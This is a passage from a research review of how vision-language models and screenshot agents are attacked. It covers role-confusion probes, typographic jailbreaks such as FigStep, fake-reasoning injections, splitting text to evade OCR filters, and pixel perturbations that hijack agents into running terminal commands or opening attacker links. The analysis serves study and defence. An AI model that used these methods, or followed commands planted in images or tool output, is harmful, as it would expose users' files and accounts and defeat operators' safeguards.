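Luo and colleagues also patched in a task that competed with one already in the prompt. This time they took the vector from a typed instruction, and compared patching it in with writing the new instruction into the system prompt. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the answer attempted the new task, and counted an answer that attempted both tasks as a success.

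| Kind of task | Original task only | New task in the system prompt | New task patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the image | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Answer format | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| Creative writing | 8% | 6% | 65% |
| Factual recall | 15% | 15% | 42% |

The researchers often overrode the task in the prompt by writing one vector directly into the right place in the model's activations. A banner might have the same effect if it could produce such a vector there. But an attacker can change only pixels, so the banner's task would have to reach that place through the model's attention, in competition with the user's request. The experiment does not show how often that would happen.

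None of the images in these experiments contained a written instruction, either. The image examples were flags, animals and food, and every instruction was typed. To connect the work to visual prompt injection, someone would have to extract the vector from a picture of the sentence "name the capital" and check whether it matches the vector from the typed sentence. The models are also small and old, and the researchers shrank every image to a width of 224 pixels, which would make most on-screen text illegible.

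The study shows that a VLM can represent a task in a form that doesn't depend on whether text or images specified it. A stranger's task and the user's could therefore have similar representations. The study doesn't show whether the model also keeps track of whose task it is.

### Who the model takes to be speaking

Language models receive a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark each part with role tags, special tokens that show whether it came from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The chain of command ranks instructions by their source, so it relies on these tags to identify the source.

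Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models often misidentify the source of text. They distinguish two ways a model might resist a command on a webpage. It might recognise that the command came from a tool and so has no authority, however it is worded. Or it might recognise a typical attack from its training, such as a request to send off a file of passwords, in which case an unfamiliar attack could succeed.

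To find out what a model takes the source to be, the researchers needed a probe that reacts to the tags and not to the writing. In real conversations the two go together, because users ask questions and models explain things. So they took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text per model and wrapped each one in every one of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. The words were identical in every version, so a linear probe trained on the activations could learn only what the tags changed. For the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, the probe gives

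$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

and corresponding scores for the other roles.

On a correctly tagged conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85 percent as reasoning. When the researchers removed all the tags, the score was 83 percent. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text. Although the probe had learned only tags, it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

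Ye and colleagues ran the test closest to an agent's situation, using 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They put text written by users inside tool tags, where an injected command would appear. The text still scored 76 to 88 percent on Userness and at most 20 percent on the score for tool output.

### How well role confusion predicts an attack

To test attacks on agents, the researchers embedded a fixed command to upload a private file in webpages that an agent had to summarise. They surrounded the command with one of 212 framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. In each of 1,000 attempts, they used a probe to measure Userness on the command alone, before the model generated any tokens. The agent uploaded the file in 2 percent of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

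A framing might raise Userness and success for separate reasons. For example, stating that the user wrote the text might itself lead the model to follow it, and the higher Userness might be a by-product. Ye and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that Userness still predicted success among framings that all named the user, and after they controlled for the role each framing stated.

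Their other experiment comes closer to a causal test. They had a language model write fake reasoning, in the style of the target model, that justified a harmful request, and added it to the request. These were jailbreaks, because the text came from the user. They then had the fake reasoning rewritten in a different style with the same argument:

| | Original style | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Average score as the model's own reasoning | 79% | 29% |
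| Attack success rate, by attempt | 61% | 10% |

Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the lowest-scoring group to 90 percent in the highest. The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60 percent of the time, and plausible ones 63 percent. If the models had evaluated the text as a claim from outside, the absurd versions should have worked much less often.

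This shows that style has a causal effect on obedience. It is weaker evidence that the effect works through the role representation, since rewriting a passage also changes many of its other properties. A more direct test would keep the text fixed and shift only the activations along the direction the probe found.

In a separate test with 100 attacks, ordinary injected commands without fake reasoning succeeded in only 0 to 2 percent of attempts on most models. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at 26 percent. Yet user-style text in tool output had scored at least 76 percent on Userness in all four models the researchers probed, including gpt-oss-20b. So a model can misidentify the source of a text and still not follow its commands. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorised such attacks. Adding fake reasoning to the same command raised success to between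 56 and 70 percent, which supports their explanation.

### From typed roles to words in a screenshot

All of these role experiments used text. Luo and colleagues used images but didn't measure which source a model attributes a task to. Together, the two lines of work make it plausible that a model treats a command in an image like any other task and then misattributes it to the user, but neither study tested both steps on the same input.

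The probe method would be easy to extend to images. A researcher could render harmless passages as pictures, place each picture once in a user's message and once in a tool result, and train a probe on the patch activations to tell the two placements apart. The image encoder doesn't receive the tags, so the patch vectors are identical in both cases when they enter the language model, and any difference the probe finds must come from the language model's layers. The researcher would then run the probe on screenshots that contain a command written in the style of a user. A probe trained on typed text could miss the signal because of the angle between text and image directions.

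Typed text and image patches produce clearly different activations, and a model might use that difference to avoid treating words in an image as instructions. But if most of the images in its training came attached to a user's message, the model may have learned to treat anything in an image as coming from the user. Screenshots also offer an attacker cues that plain text lacks, such as a box that looks like a message from the operating system.

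### Four explanations for obedience

The four claims are meant to test whether models obey pictured commands because of shared features: a pictured command activates the same features or task vector as a typed one, and the model then acts on it. Shared features can't be a sufficient explanation, though some evidence supports it, including the cross-modal task vectors and the near-perfect obedience to a lone pictured instruction in *Render Before Reading*. A command typed into a webpage has all the features of typed text, yet on most models in Ye and colleagues' test it failed at least 98 percent of the time, so the partial overlap between pictured and typed commands is unlikely to explain obedience alone.

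A model that represents a command in an image may follow it because it mistakes the command for the user's. Of the four explanations, this one has the best quantitative support, though only for typed text. Models prefer typed instructions when these conflict with instructions in an image, which shows that they treat the two channels differently. But this is only weak evidence against source confusion, since a model may take both instructions to be the user's and still prefer one.

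A model may also correctly identify the source of words in an image and still follow them because its training rewarded doing so. Developers want models to answer the question on a photographed worksheet, for example. Training meant to improve safety can reward this too. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) took 7,192 examples that teach a model to rank system instructions above user requests, made a second version of each with the user's request rendered as an image, and drew equally on the two sets for training. In half the examples, the request is compatible with the system instruction, and the model learns to carry out words in a picture because they really are the user's. In the other half, the two conflict, and the model learns to follow the system instruction. This may not help with the newsletter banner, which needn't conflict with any system instruction. Nothing in this design teaches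 the model that words in a picture may come from someone other than the user.

The last possibility is that models get too little adversarial training on images. Developers train models on attacks to make them resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model that learns through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, so that OpenAI can fix those weaknesses before release. If most of the attacks in such training are typed, the resistance may not carry over to the same command in a picture. This fits the argument that models memorise attacks, because a memorised pattern of typed words need not match the same words in a picture.

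These explanations can hold together, and a successful injection may well need both a shared task representation and a mistake about the source. They do make different predictions about commands that a model obeys:

| Explanation | What researchers should find | What should stop the obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | The pictured command produces the same task vector as the typed one | Removing that vector while leaving the source signal alone |
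| Confusion about the source | Patches showing the command score high on Userness | Shifting the source signal towards "tool" while leaving the command alone |
| Training that rewards obedience | The same patches score low on Userness, and the model obeys anyway | Training on pictures with text from strangers |
| Too little adversarial training on images | The model resists the typed command in a tool result but obeys the pictured one, with similar Userness for both | Training on pictured attacks, with less effect on unfamiliar ones |

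The most informative test would compare the Userness of the patches in attacks that succeed and attacks that fail. If it were high only in the successful attacks, that would suggest the model confuses the source of the commands. If it were low in both, the two explanations based on training would remain. Researchers could separate those by putting the same commands into tool results as typed text. If the model obeyed the typed commands just as often, a lack of adversarial training on images in particular couldn't be the reason.

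A correlation would still need to be tested with an intervention. The cleanest one shifts only the source signal on the patches that show the command, then checks that the model can still transcribe the command and complete the user's task. If the model follows the command less often but can still do both, it had been following the command because it misidentified the command's source. The edit may also have to cover patches that show something else, since the image encoder can copy parts of the command into them. The result may differ between models, as the favoured modality did in Hua and colleagues' study.

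## Harmful requests written inside images

A forbidden request comes from the user whether they type it or upload a picture of it. Jailbreaks with pictured text therefore test whether a model refuses words in an image as it would the same words typed, without also testing whether it can identify their source. If images and text shared every feature that matters for refusing, a model would refuse both equally often.

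### Why a picture might get past a refusal

Suppose a user wants instructions for breaking into a neighbour's flat. If the user types the request, some services filter the text before the model receives it, and the model itself has learned to refuse. A filter that checks only typed text misses the request if the user uploads a picture of it and types "please answer the question in the image".

The model's own safety training may also fail to make it refuse these requests. Developers often take a language model that already refuses harmful requests, attach an image encoder and continue training. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, point out that unsafe image data is harder to collect than unsafe text, so vision-language models typically inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training on images. A model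 can also represent the same concept along different directions in images and in text. If refusal depends on a direction learned from typed requests, a request written inside an image may activate that direction too weakly to trigger a refusal.

Writing a harmful request inside an image could also make a jailbreak less likely to work, because the model may misread the words or be less inclined to follow them. Researchers have found both effects.

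### FigStep and MM-SafetyBench

Two studies from 2023 showed that harmful requests written inside images could get past a model's refusals. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) reworded forbidden questions as headings of unfinished lists, put each list in an image, and used a harmless typed prompt to ask the model to complete it. They tested 500 questions on six open models and counted a question as a success if any of five attempts produced a forbidden answer. On average, typed questions succeeded 44.8 percent of the time, while FigStep succeeded 82.5 percent of the time.

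A smaller test with 50 questions shows how much of this came from the image. These are the success rates by question, again with five attempts each:

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32% | 18% |
| All of FigStep's wording, typed | 60% | 30% |
| Plain question in an image | 0% | 26% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% |

Moving the plain question into an image didn't help against LLaVA at all. With FigStep's wording, the image added 32 points on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT-4, so the attack needed both the image and the unfinished list. (A third model, CogVLM, handled typed questions so badly that its low rates say little about refusal.)

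In FigStep, the typed text and the text in the image work together, whereas Gong and colleagues describe prompt injection as a "power struggle" between the two. Even a filter that also reads images can be bypassed. According to Gong and colleagues, GPT-4V already used OCR to detect harmful images, and they got around it by splitting the text into harmless pieces.

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) put only the key phrase of a harmful question in the image and referred to it indirectly in the typed question. Their benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each with three images: a generated picture of the phrase's subject, the written phrase, and both together. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, typed questions succeeded 41.0 percent of the time, generated pictures 45.4 percent and written phrases 71.5 percent.

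The rise from 5 to 77 percent that later papers often quote is for a single scenario, illegal activity, with both kinds of image together. The average includes legal, financial and health advice, where LLaVA's answers to 79 to 92 percent of typed questions already counted as unsafe. Some models had low attack success rates because they misread the image or described it instead of answering, so Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model actually refuses.

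### A thousand prompts, typed and pictured

In April 2026, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg repeated the comparison on newer models in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They call the attack typographic prompt injection, but the tests are jailbreaks, because no user instruction competes with the harmful prompt.

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that other researchers had strengthened with known jailbreak methods. Each model received every prompt once as typed text and twelve times as an image, with black text on a white square of 1024 by 1024 pixels and a different font size each time, from 6 to 28 pixels. Each image came with a neutral typed instruction to follow the instructions in it. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted any information that could help with the harmful aim, even if it came with warnings. They had switched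 off the external filters on the three commercial models, so missing text filters can't explain the results.

The table gives success rates by prompt:

| Model | Typed | Image, 6-pixel font | Image, best font size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 48.2% |

Harmful requests succeeded much more often when typed than when written inside images on GPT-4o and Claude. The gap was smaller on Mistral and almost absent on Qwen3-VL. For requests inside images, the success rate rose steeply as text size increased from 6 to 10 pixels and then levelled off, presumably because the models could by then read the text.

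The researchers also distorted the 20-pixel images in nine ways (they count ten, including the undistorted version). Noise, a grey background, low contrast and inverted colours changed success rates by about three points at most. The other five did more:

| Distortion | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
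| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Rotation cut the success rate on Claude by more than half, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable. A summary by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues on Cisco's blog correctly lists Claude among the models for which a mild rotation roughly halves the rate.

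The choice of prompts favours typed text. About 23 percent of them contain strings that the GCG algorithm optimised to work when typed. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4 percent of the time when typed and 4.9 percent as images. Without them, the gap narrows to about 23 percent typed and 8 percent as images, but another 58 percent of the prompts are jailbreaks that people also wrote to be typed. The experiment shows that, on some models, jailbreaks written to be typed succeed much less often as images. It didn't include plain harmful requests, so it can't show whether a model refuses those more often as text or as images.

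### The same comparison on other models

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) also found that harmful requests succeeded less often as images than as text on every model tested with both. Its attack repeatedly tries random variations of a request. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 87 percent of typed requests to GPT-4o and 56 percent of requests written inside images.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing plain requests on newer models. Ten open VLMs were given 472 harmful requests and refused an average of 92.6 percent when the request was typed, and 87.5 percent when it appeared as text in an image next to a neutral typed question about the steps involved. Gemma 4 31B refused more often when the request was in an image (99.5 against 94.5 percent), while GLM-4.1V refused less often (61.7 against 79.2 percent).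 The typed text also differed between the two versions, and the researchers had chosen requests that models usually refuse as text, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, the gap is far smaller than FigStep's in 2023.

FigStep now works much better on some models than on others. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, with one attempt per request. It succeeded on 3.0 percent of requests to GPT-5.2 and 4.0 percent to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on 33.0 percent to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 percent to Qwen3-VL-235B. They didn't test FigStep's wording as typed text, but they did compare coded messages whose key and text were given either as typed nonsense words or as pictured symbols. With five attempts, Haiku answered 10.7 percent of the typed messages and 40.9 percent of the pictured ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the rates were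 nearly equal, at 15.1 and 14.5 percent. In riddles that hinted at a forbidden concept, typed versions succeeded more often than pictured ones on all five models with results for both.

Safety instructions only partly protect a model. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested detailed instructions on two open reasoning models, and with the most effective ones, FigStep still succeeded in 22.9 percent of cases on one model and 25.2 percent on the other.

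Whether the image helps the attacker therefore depends on the model and the kind of prompt. An explanation has to account for why it helps in some cases and hinders in others.

### The distance between an image and its text

Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that an attack works better when the model represents the image much as it would represent the typed prompt. To test this, they used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which turn a whole text or image into one vector. For each prompt and its image, they scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured the distance $d$ between them.

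For vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1, distance and cosine similarity carry the same information:

$$d^2 = \|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,a\cdot b, \qquad \cos = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

With JinaCLIP, the average distance between an image and its text fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which means the cosine rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. Unrelated vectors at right angles would have a cosine of 0 and a distance of 1.41, so even at 28 pixels the images were far from their text. Some of the remaining distance probably reflects the modality gap, the general separation between image and text embeddings. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the cosine rose from 0.52 at 6 pixels to 0.73 at 26.

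The researchers then correlated the average distance at each font size with the success rate at that size. The correlation coefficient $r$, which is −1 when success falls in a straight line as distance grows, was between −0.71 and −0.93 for the eight combinations of embedding model and attacked model. Across the distortions, it ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. Cisco concludes in its summary that distance could serve as a warning sign for risky images that takes little compute.

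### Legibility could produce the same correlations

Each font-size correlation rests on twelve averages, and the two smallest fonts contribute most of it. Recalculating it from the published averages, without the 6- and 8-pixel fonts, gives a different picture:

| Attacked model | JinaCLIP, all sizes | JinaCLIP, from 10 pixels | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, from 10 pixels |
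|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.2 | −0.84 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.8 | −0.81 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.1 | −0.90 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.6 | −0.93 | −0.6 |

With ten points, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level. Only Claude's +0.8 does, and it has the wrong sign. Differences between readable font sizes may be mostly noise. Qwen3-VL's success rate for undistorted 20-pixel text was 48.2 percent in the font-size experiment and 43.4 percent in the distortion experiment, a gap of 4.8 points at the same size. Its rates across all sizes from 10 to 28 pixels differ by at most 6.8 points.

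Legibility is a simpler explanation for the overall pattern. Tiny letters are hard to read for both the embedding model and the attacked model. The embedding model then places the image further from its text, and the attacked model can't carry out a request it can't read. Distance and attack success would therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The distortions provide some evidence against distance as the cause. For Mistral, moderate blur gave a JinaCLIP distance of 1.162 and a success rate of 73.5 percent, while a 30-degree rotation gave a slightly smaller distance, 1.150, and a success rate of only 37.7 percent. Distance also doesn't identify the dangerous prompts. Images of prompts from GPTFuzz, an automatic jailbreak generator, had the smallest average distance of the four attack types in the collection (1.07), but none of them worked on GPT-4o, although half did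 as typed text. Prompts from another generator, TAP, had a distance of 1.12 and a success rate of 38.4 percent.

The distance is also measured with separate embedding models rather than the attacked models themselves. The strongest font-size correlation, −0.93, is between Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL, which come from the same family and may have trouble reading the same letters. The inner workings of GPT-4o and Claude aren't public, so the distance is at best a rough stand-in for what happens inside them.

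Representing an image more like the text it contains can't always make harmful requests more successful. If the two were represented identically, the model should respond to the image as it does to typed text. On GPT-4o, that would raise the success rate of these prompts from 8 percent towards the 36 percent they reach when typed. But on LLaVA, FigStep's wording worked less well typed than shown as an image, so a closer match should lower its success rate.

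Defenders would also struggle to use the measure, since calculating it requires knowing the text in the image. They could extract that text with OCR, but then they could check the words directly. Cisco's summary suggests comparing images with known injections instead, which would help only against attacks similar to the known ones.

A causal test would need an open model, such as Qwen3-VL-4B, and measurements for individual prompts. The researcher would keep only images that the model can transcribe correctly. They would shift the activations of the image patches that contain the text towards those of the typed words, or away from them, and check whether compliance changes while transcription stays the same. Shifts of equal size in random directions would serve as one control. Harmless requests would serve as another, to show whether the shift weakens refusal specifically or makes the model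 more willing to follow any pictured instruction.

Transcription needs a separate check because a model can identify commands in an image without carrying them out. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini identified more than 90 percent of commands written in images to add or reformat text, but carried out far fewer.

### Refusal signals for text and images

Gong and colleagues looked for refusal inside the attacked models by plotting last-layer activations for harmless and forbidden questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were clearly separated when FigStep's wording was given as text but overlapped when it was shown as an image. Two-dimensional plots like these distort distances, so the overlap only hints that the models no longer distinguished between the groups.

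In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how an image shifts a model's activations, and then edited that shift. They compared requests that included an image with the same requests when a caption replaced the image. A linear probe trained on the captioned versions separated safe from harmful requests with about 90 percent accuracy in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B. The same probe classified about 70 percent of the harmful requests as safe when they came with images. Successful jailbreaks had also shifted much more towards the "safe" side than failed ones.

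To undo the shift, the researchers took the safety direction $s$, the difference between the average activations for safe and harmful captioned requests. If $x_{\text{img}}$ is the activation with the image and $x_{\text{cap}}$ the activation with the caption, the edited activation is

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{img}} - \frac{(x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}})\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat{x}\cdot s = x_{\text{cap}}\cdot s$, so the edit sets the safety reading to its value for the captioned request. It leaves components perpendicular to $s$ unchanged. If the reading is −2 for the captioned request and +1 for the pictured one, the edit changes it from +1 to −2.

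FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 62.4 to 8.5 percent. The success rate for the written phrases from MM-SafetyBench fell from 69.3 to 39.7 percent, below the 49.2 percent for typed questions. This is good evidence that, in these older models, requests written in images succeeded because the refusal signal was too weak. The caption supplies only one number for each edited layer, so the model isn't answering the caption instead of the image.

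An image can weaken the refusal signal even if it contains no words. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), MiMo-VL refused 93.9 percent of typed harmful requests when they were sent alone and 67.9 percent when they were sent with a blank image. Blocking later positions from attending to the image raised the refusal rate to 96.0 percent. The refusal signal had already moved before the answer began in three of the five models studied, but not in the other two. Part of FigStep's success may therefore come from the mere presence of an image.

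Li and colleagues found 48 to 130 neurons per model that drive the refusal of typed requests, and switched them off by setting them to their average values for safe requests. Refusals of direct harmful requests, averaged over eight conditions with and without images, fell by 43 percentage points. Refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral typed question fell by 20 points. The same search on harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect. Refusing a picture thus seems to depend partly on the mechanism for refusing text.

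Written words appear to trigger that mechanism more reliably than pictured objects do. With the neutral question, models refused 62 to 100 percent of requests written in an image and 10 to 93 percent of harmful pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that reading the words reactivates the model's refusal of text. If so, words in an image would be activating features for typed language, although the refusal rates alone can't prove it.

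In newer models, the shift that Zou and colleagues found isn't always in the same direction. D'Incà and colleagues derived a refusal direction from typed requests alone and found that Gemma 3's activations for images shifted towards refusal whether the images were safe or not. After they subtracted the average activation for plain coloured images, activations for unsafe images shifted towards refusal and those for safe images shifted away from it. Zou and colleagues compared each request with its captioned version, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

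Strengthening the corrected signal restored many refusals. On a set of harmful images with written jailbreak cues, Qwen3-VL 8B's refusal rate rose from 62.0 to 98.3 percent, and Gemma 3 4B's from 17.9 to 59.2 percent. These results show that the models could still refuse, but they don't show that a missing signal caused the original failure, because the method pushes activations further towards refusal instead of matching those of a typed request. The method can also interfere with harmless questions. Qwen3.5 9B's score on a general test of image understanding fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to excessive refusals.

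## Image perturbations that carry instructions without readable words

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop replaces the newsletter banner with a slightly altered photo of a kettle that contains no words. If the agent still signs up for the newsletter, an image can control it without containing text for it to read. Switching off the model's ability to read would then leave the agent exposed to such images, though the perturbation might still act through the same features as a written instruction.

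### Attacks on the embedding and attacks on the output

In an embedding attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels of an image $x$ that brings the encoded image close to a target:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(f(x+\delta),\, r\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $r$ is the target representation, $D$ measures the distance between the encoder's output and $r$, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much any pixel value may change. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with the representation of another picture as the target. The attacker needs only an encoder, and public ones such as CLIP can stand in for the unknown encoder of a commercial model.

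An output attack replaces the distance with a measure of how unlikely the model is to write the attacker's chosen text. It needs the whole model, because the optimisation has to trace each pixel's effect through every layer. The activations in between can take any values that produce the chosen text.

Embedding attacks are effective at changing how a model describes an image. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7 for such attacks.

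Getting a model to give one particular answer seems to be much harder. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) studied perturbations that teachers could add to exercises to expose students who cheat with AI. Its best configurations produced the designated answer in 8.7 percent of cases, averaged over five small or older GPT models. This is far below the success rates of the description attacks, though the models and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

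### CrossInject adds a perturbed photo to a written command

In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) tried to convey an instruction through an embedding attack. Their method, CrossInject, first uses an image generator to draw the instruction. For "Help me polish my words", the picture shows a person polishing their words in an empty room. CrossInject then alters a harmless photo until several public encoders represent it much like that picture.

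The researchers attacked two agents they had built. One wrote recipes from photos of ingredients and the other wrote poems about landscapes. Each ran on Qwen2-VL or Phi-3.5-vision. The attacker wanted them to do an unrelated task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Besides perturbing the photo, CrossInject placed the instruction as typed text in a document or webpage that the agent consulted, and added optimised text to the user's command.

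An ablation study shows how much the photo contributed. These are success rates by attempt for the sentiment task, with the other two parts of the attack always present:

| Agent and model | Unaltered photo | Random noise | Aligned with the instruction's text | Aligned with the generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, Qwen2-VL | 69.0% | 68.7% | 87.0% | 97.0% |
| Recipes, Phi-3.5-vision | 73.3% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
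| Poems, Qwen2-VL | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 84.0% |
| Poems, Phi-3.5-vision | 67.3% | 66.3% | 68.7% | 90.0% |

The perturbation raised the average from 72 to 90 percent, and random noise had no effect, so the perturbation's content matters. But the attack mostly worked without it. An older method that hid the instruction in the photo and used no injected text scored 0 percent in every setting. CrossInject therefore shows that a perturbation can make a model more likely to follow an instruction it also receives in writing, but not that the photo can deliver the instruction by itself. CrossInject's attacker could also edit the user's message, which the owner of the kettle shop can't do.

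Aligning the photo with the generated picture of someone doing the task worked better than aligning it with the text of the instruction, by 11 points on average. Wang and colleagues had expected this because of the modality gap, and it fits the evidence that CLIP-like encoders represent the same concept along different directions in images and text. The opposite result would have been a hint of shared features.

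### Where AgentHijack's attacks fail

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes an output attack on complete screenshot agents. The researchers placed an altered image on webpages that an agent visited during a harmless task. The image was meant to make the agent type a harmful command into a terminal, for example to copy a private key, change a settings file or stop a service. The researchers optimised each image on the same model they later attacked.

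They combined 15 harmful goals with two kinds of page and four harmless tasks, which gave 120 cases for each of five models. For every case they recorded separately whether the target text appeared, whether the agent's software accepted it as the intended action, and whether the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted:

| Model | Target text appears | Text becomes an action | Action has its effect |
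|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

No attack on UI-TARS took effect, although judging by its text output alone would make it the most vulnerable of the five models. It often clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions. Aguvis tended to write explanations or broken commands that the software couldn't use, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting. Even a command that the software accepted could fail because the wrong window was active or the steps ran in the wrong order. Of the 122 attacks that took effect, 67 were on Qwen3.5-4B.

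The agent's software may not account for the whole drop from 84.5 to 47.0 percent. The paper lists all three rates for the same online cases, but elsewhere describes the text rate as measured offline on stored screenshots. If the text rate was measured offline, part of the drop happened when the image moved to a live page, where rendering, cropping and compression changed its pixels.

The harmless tasks probably made the attack easier. All of them required the agent to open a terminal and write something there, so following the harmful command was only a small change from what the agent was already doing. In one successful case, the agent opened a terminal, copied the attacker's file and then returned to the user's installation task. A shopping agent with no access to a terminal would be a harder target for the same command.

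The altered image also worked only at its trained position, producing the target text in 11 of 12 tests there and in none of 96 tests across eight surrounding positions. A written banner keeps its meaning when it moves across the page, so the altered image can't have worked the way text does.

### Attention on the planted image

On a real website, the attacker rarely controls where an image appears. Two searches for the same product can show the same photo in different places, with different products and advertisements around it. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Chameleon, an attack built for these conditions. The attacker is an ordinary user who uploads a picture and doesn't know where it will appear or what the victim has asked the agent to do, but has full access to the agent's model.

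The researchers imitated six shopping, video, music and social media sites and varied the content around the image. An attack succeeded only if the model produced the exact command to open the attacker's web address. Two earlier methods had average success rates by screenshot of 4 to 11 percent, depending on the model. Chameleon averaged 16.6 percent on Qwen2-VL, 26.2 on UI-TARS, 32.6 on OS-Atlas and 50.1 on LLaVA-1.5.

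The paper's attention maps cover only one successful attack, where the model's attention was concentrated on the planted image, and one failed attack, where it was spread over the screenshot. The training results are better evidence that attention matters. Chameleon penalises perturbations that leave too much attention on the rest of the page, and without this penalty the average success rate fell from 32.6 to 28.0 percent on OS-Atlas and from 50.1 to 42.6 percent on LLaVA. Holding the model's attention helps, but the attack keeps most of its success rate without the penalty. Training on 100 hand-collected screenshots instead of the simulated pages lowered the success rate by about 16 points on both models.

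Attention shows which patches the model takes information from, but not what that information is. Some perturbation attacks also work without concentrated attention. *Hidden Tail* (2025) describes images that make a model keep writing far beyond a normal answer, with attention spread across the entire altered image. That attack doesn't aim to cause a particular action, so the two results are compatible, but a monitor that looked for attention fixed on one image would miss it.

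*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for its attack, which alters only an advertisement or product picture on an otherwise trusted page. Attention weights sum to one, so if the altered patches draw most of the attention, less is left for the rest of the page. Across four open models, the attack got agents to name the next action the attacker wanted in 95 to 98 percent of 163 tasks. On SeeAct, an agent framework that must also locate the matching button, the full attack succeeded in 70 to 97 percent.

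These rates are far higher than Chameleon's, mostly because MIRAGE has an easier task, optimising a picture for one known screenshot. The attacker again has full access to the model, which the researchers list as a limitation. They expect closed models to require a different version of the attack.

### An expensive item that passes for the cheapest

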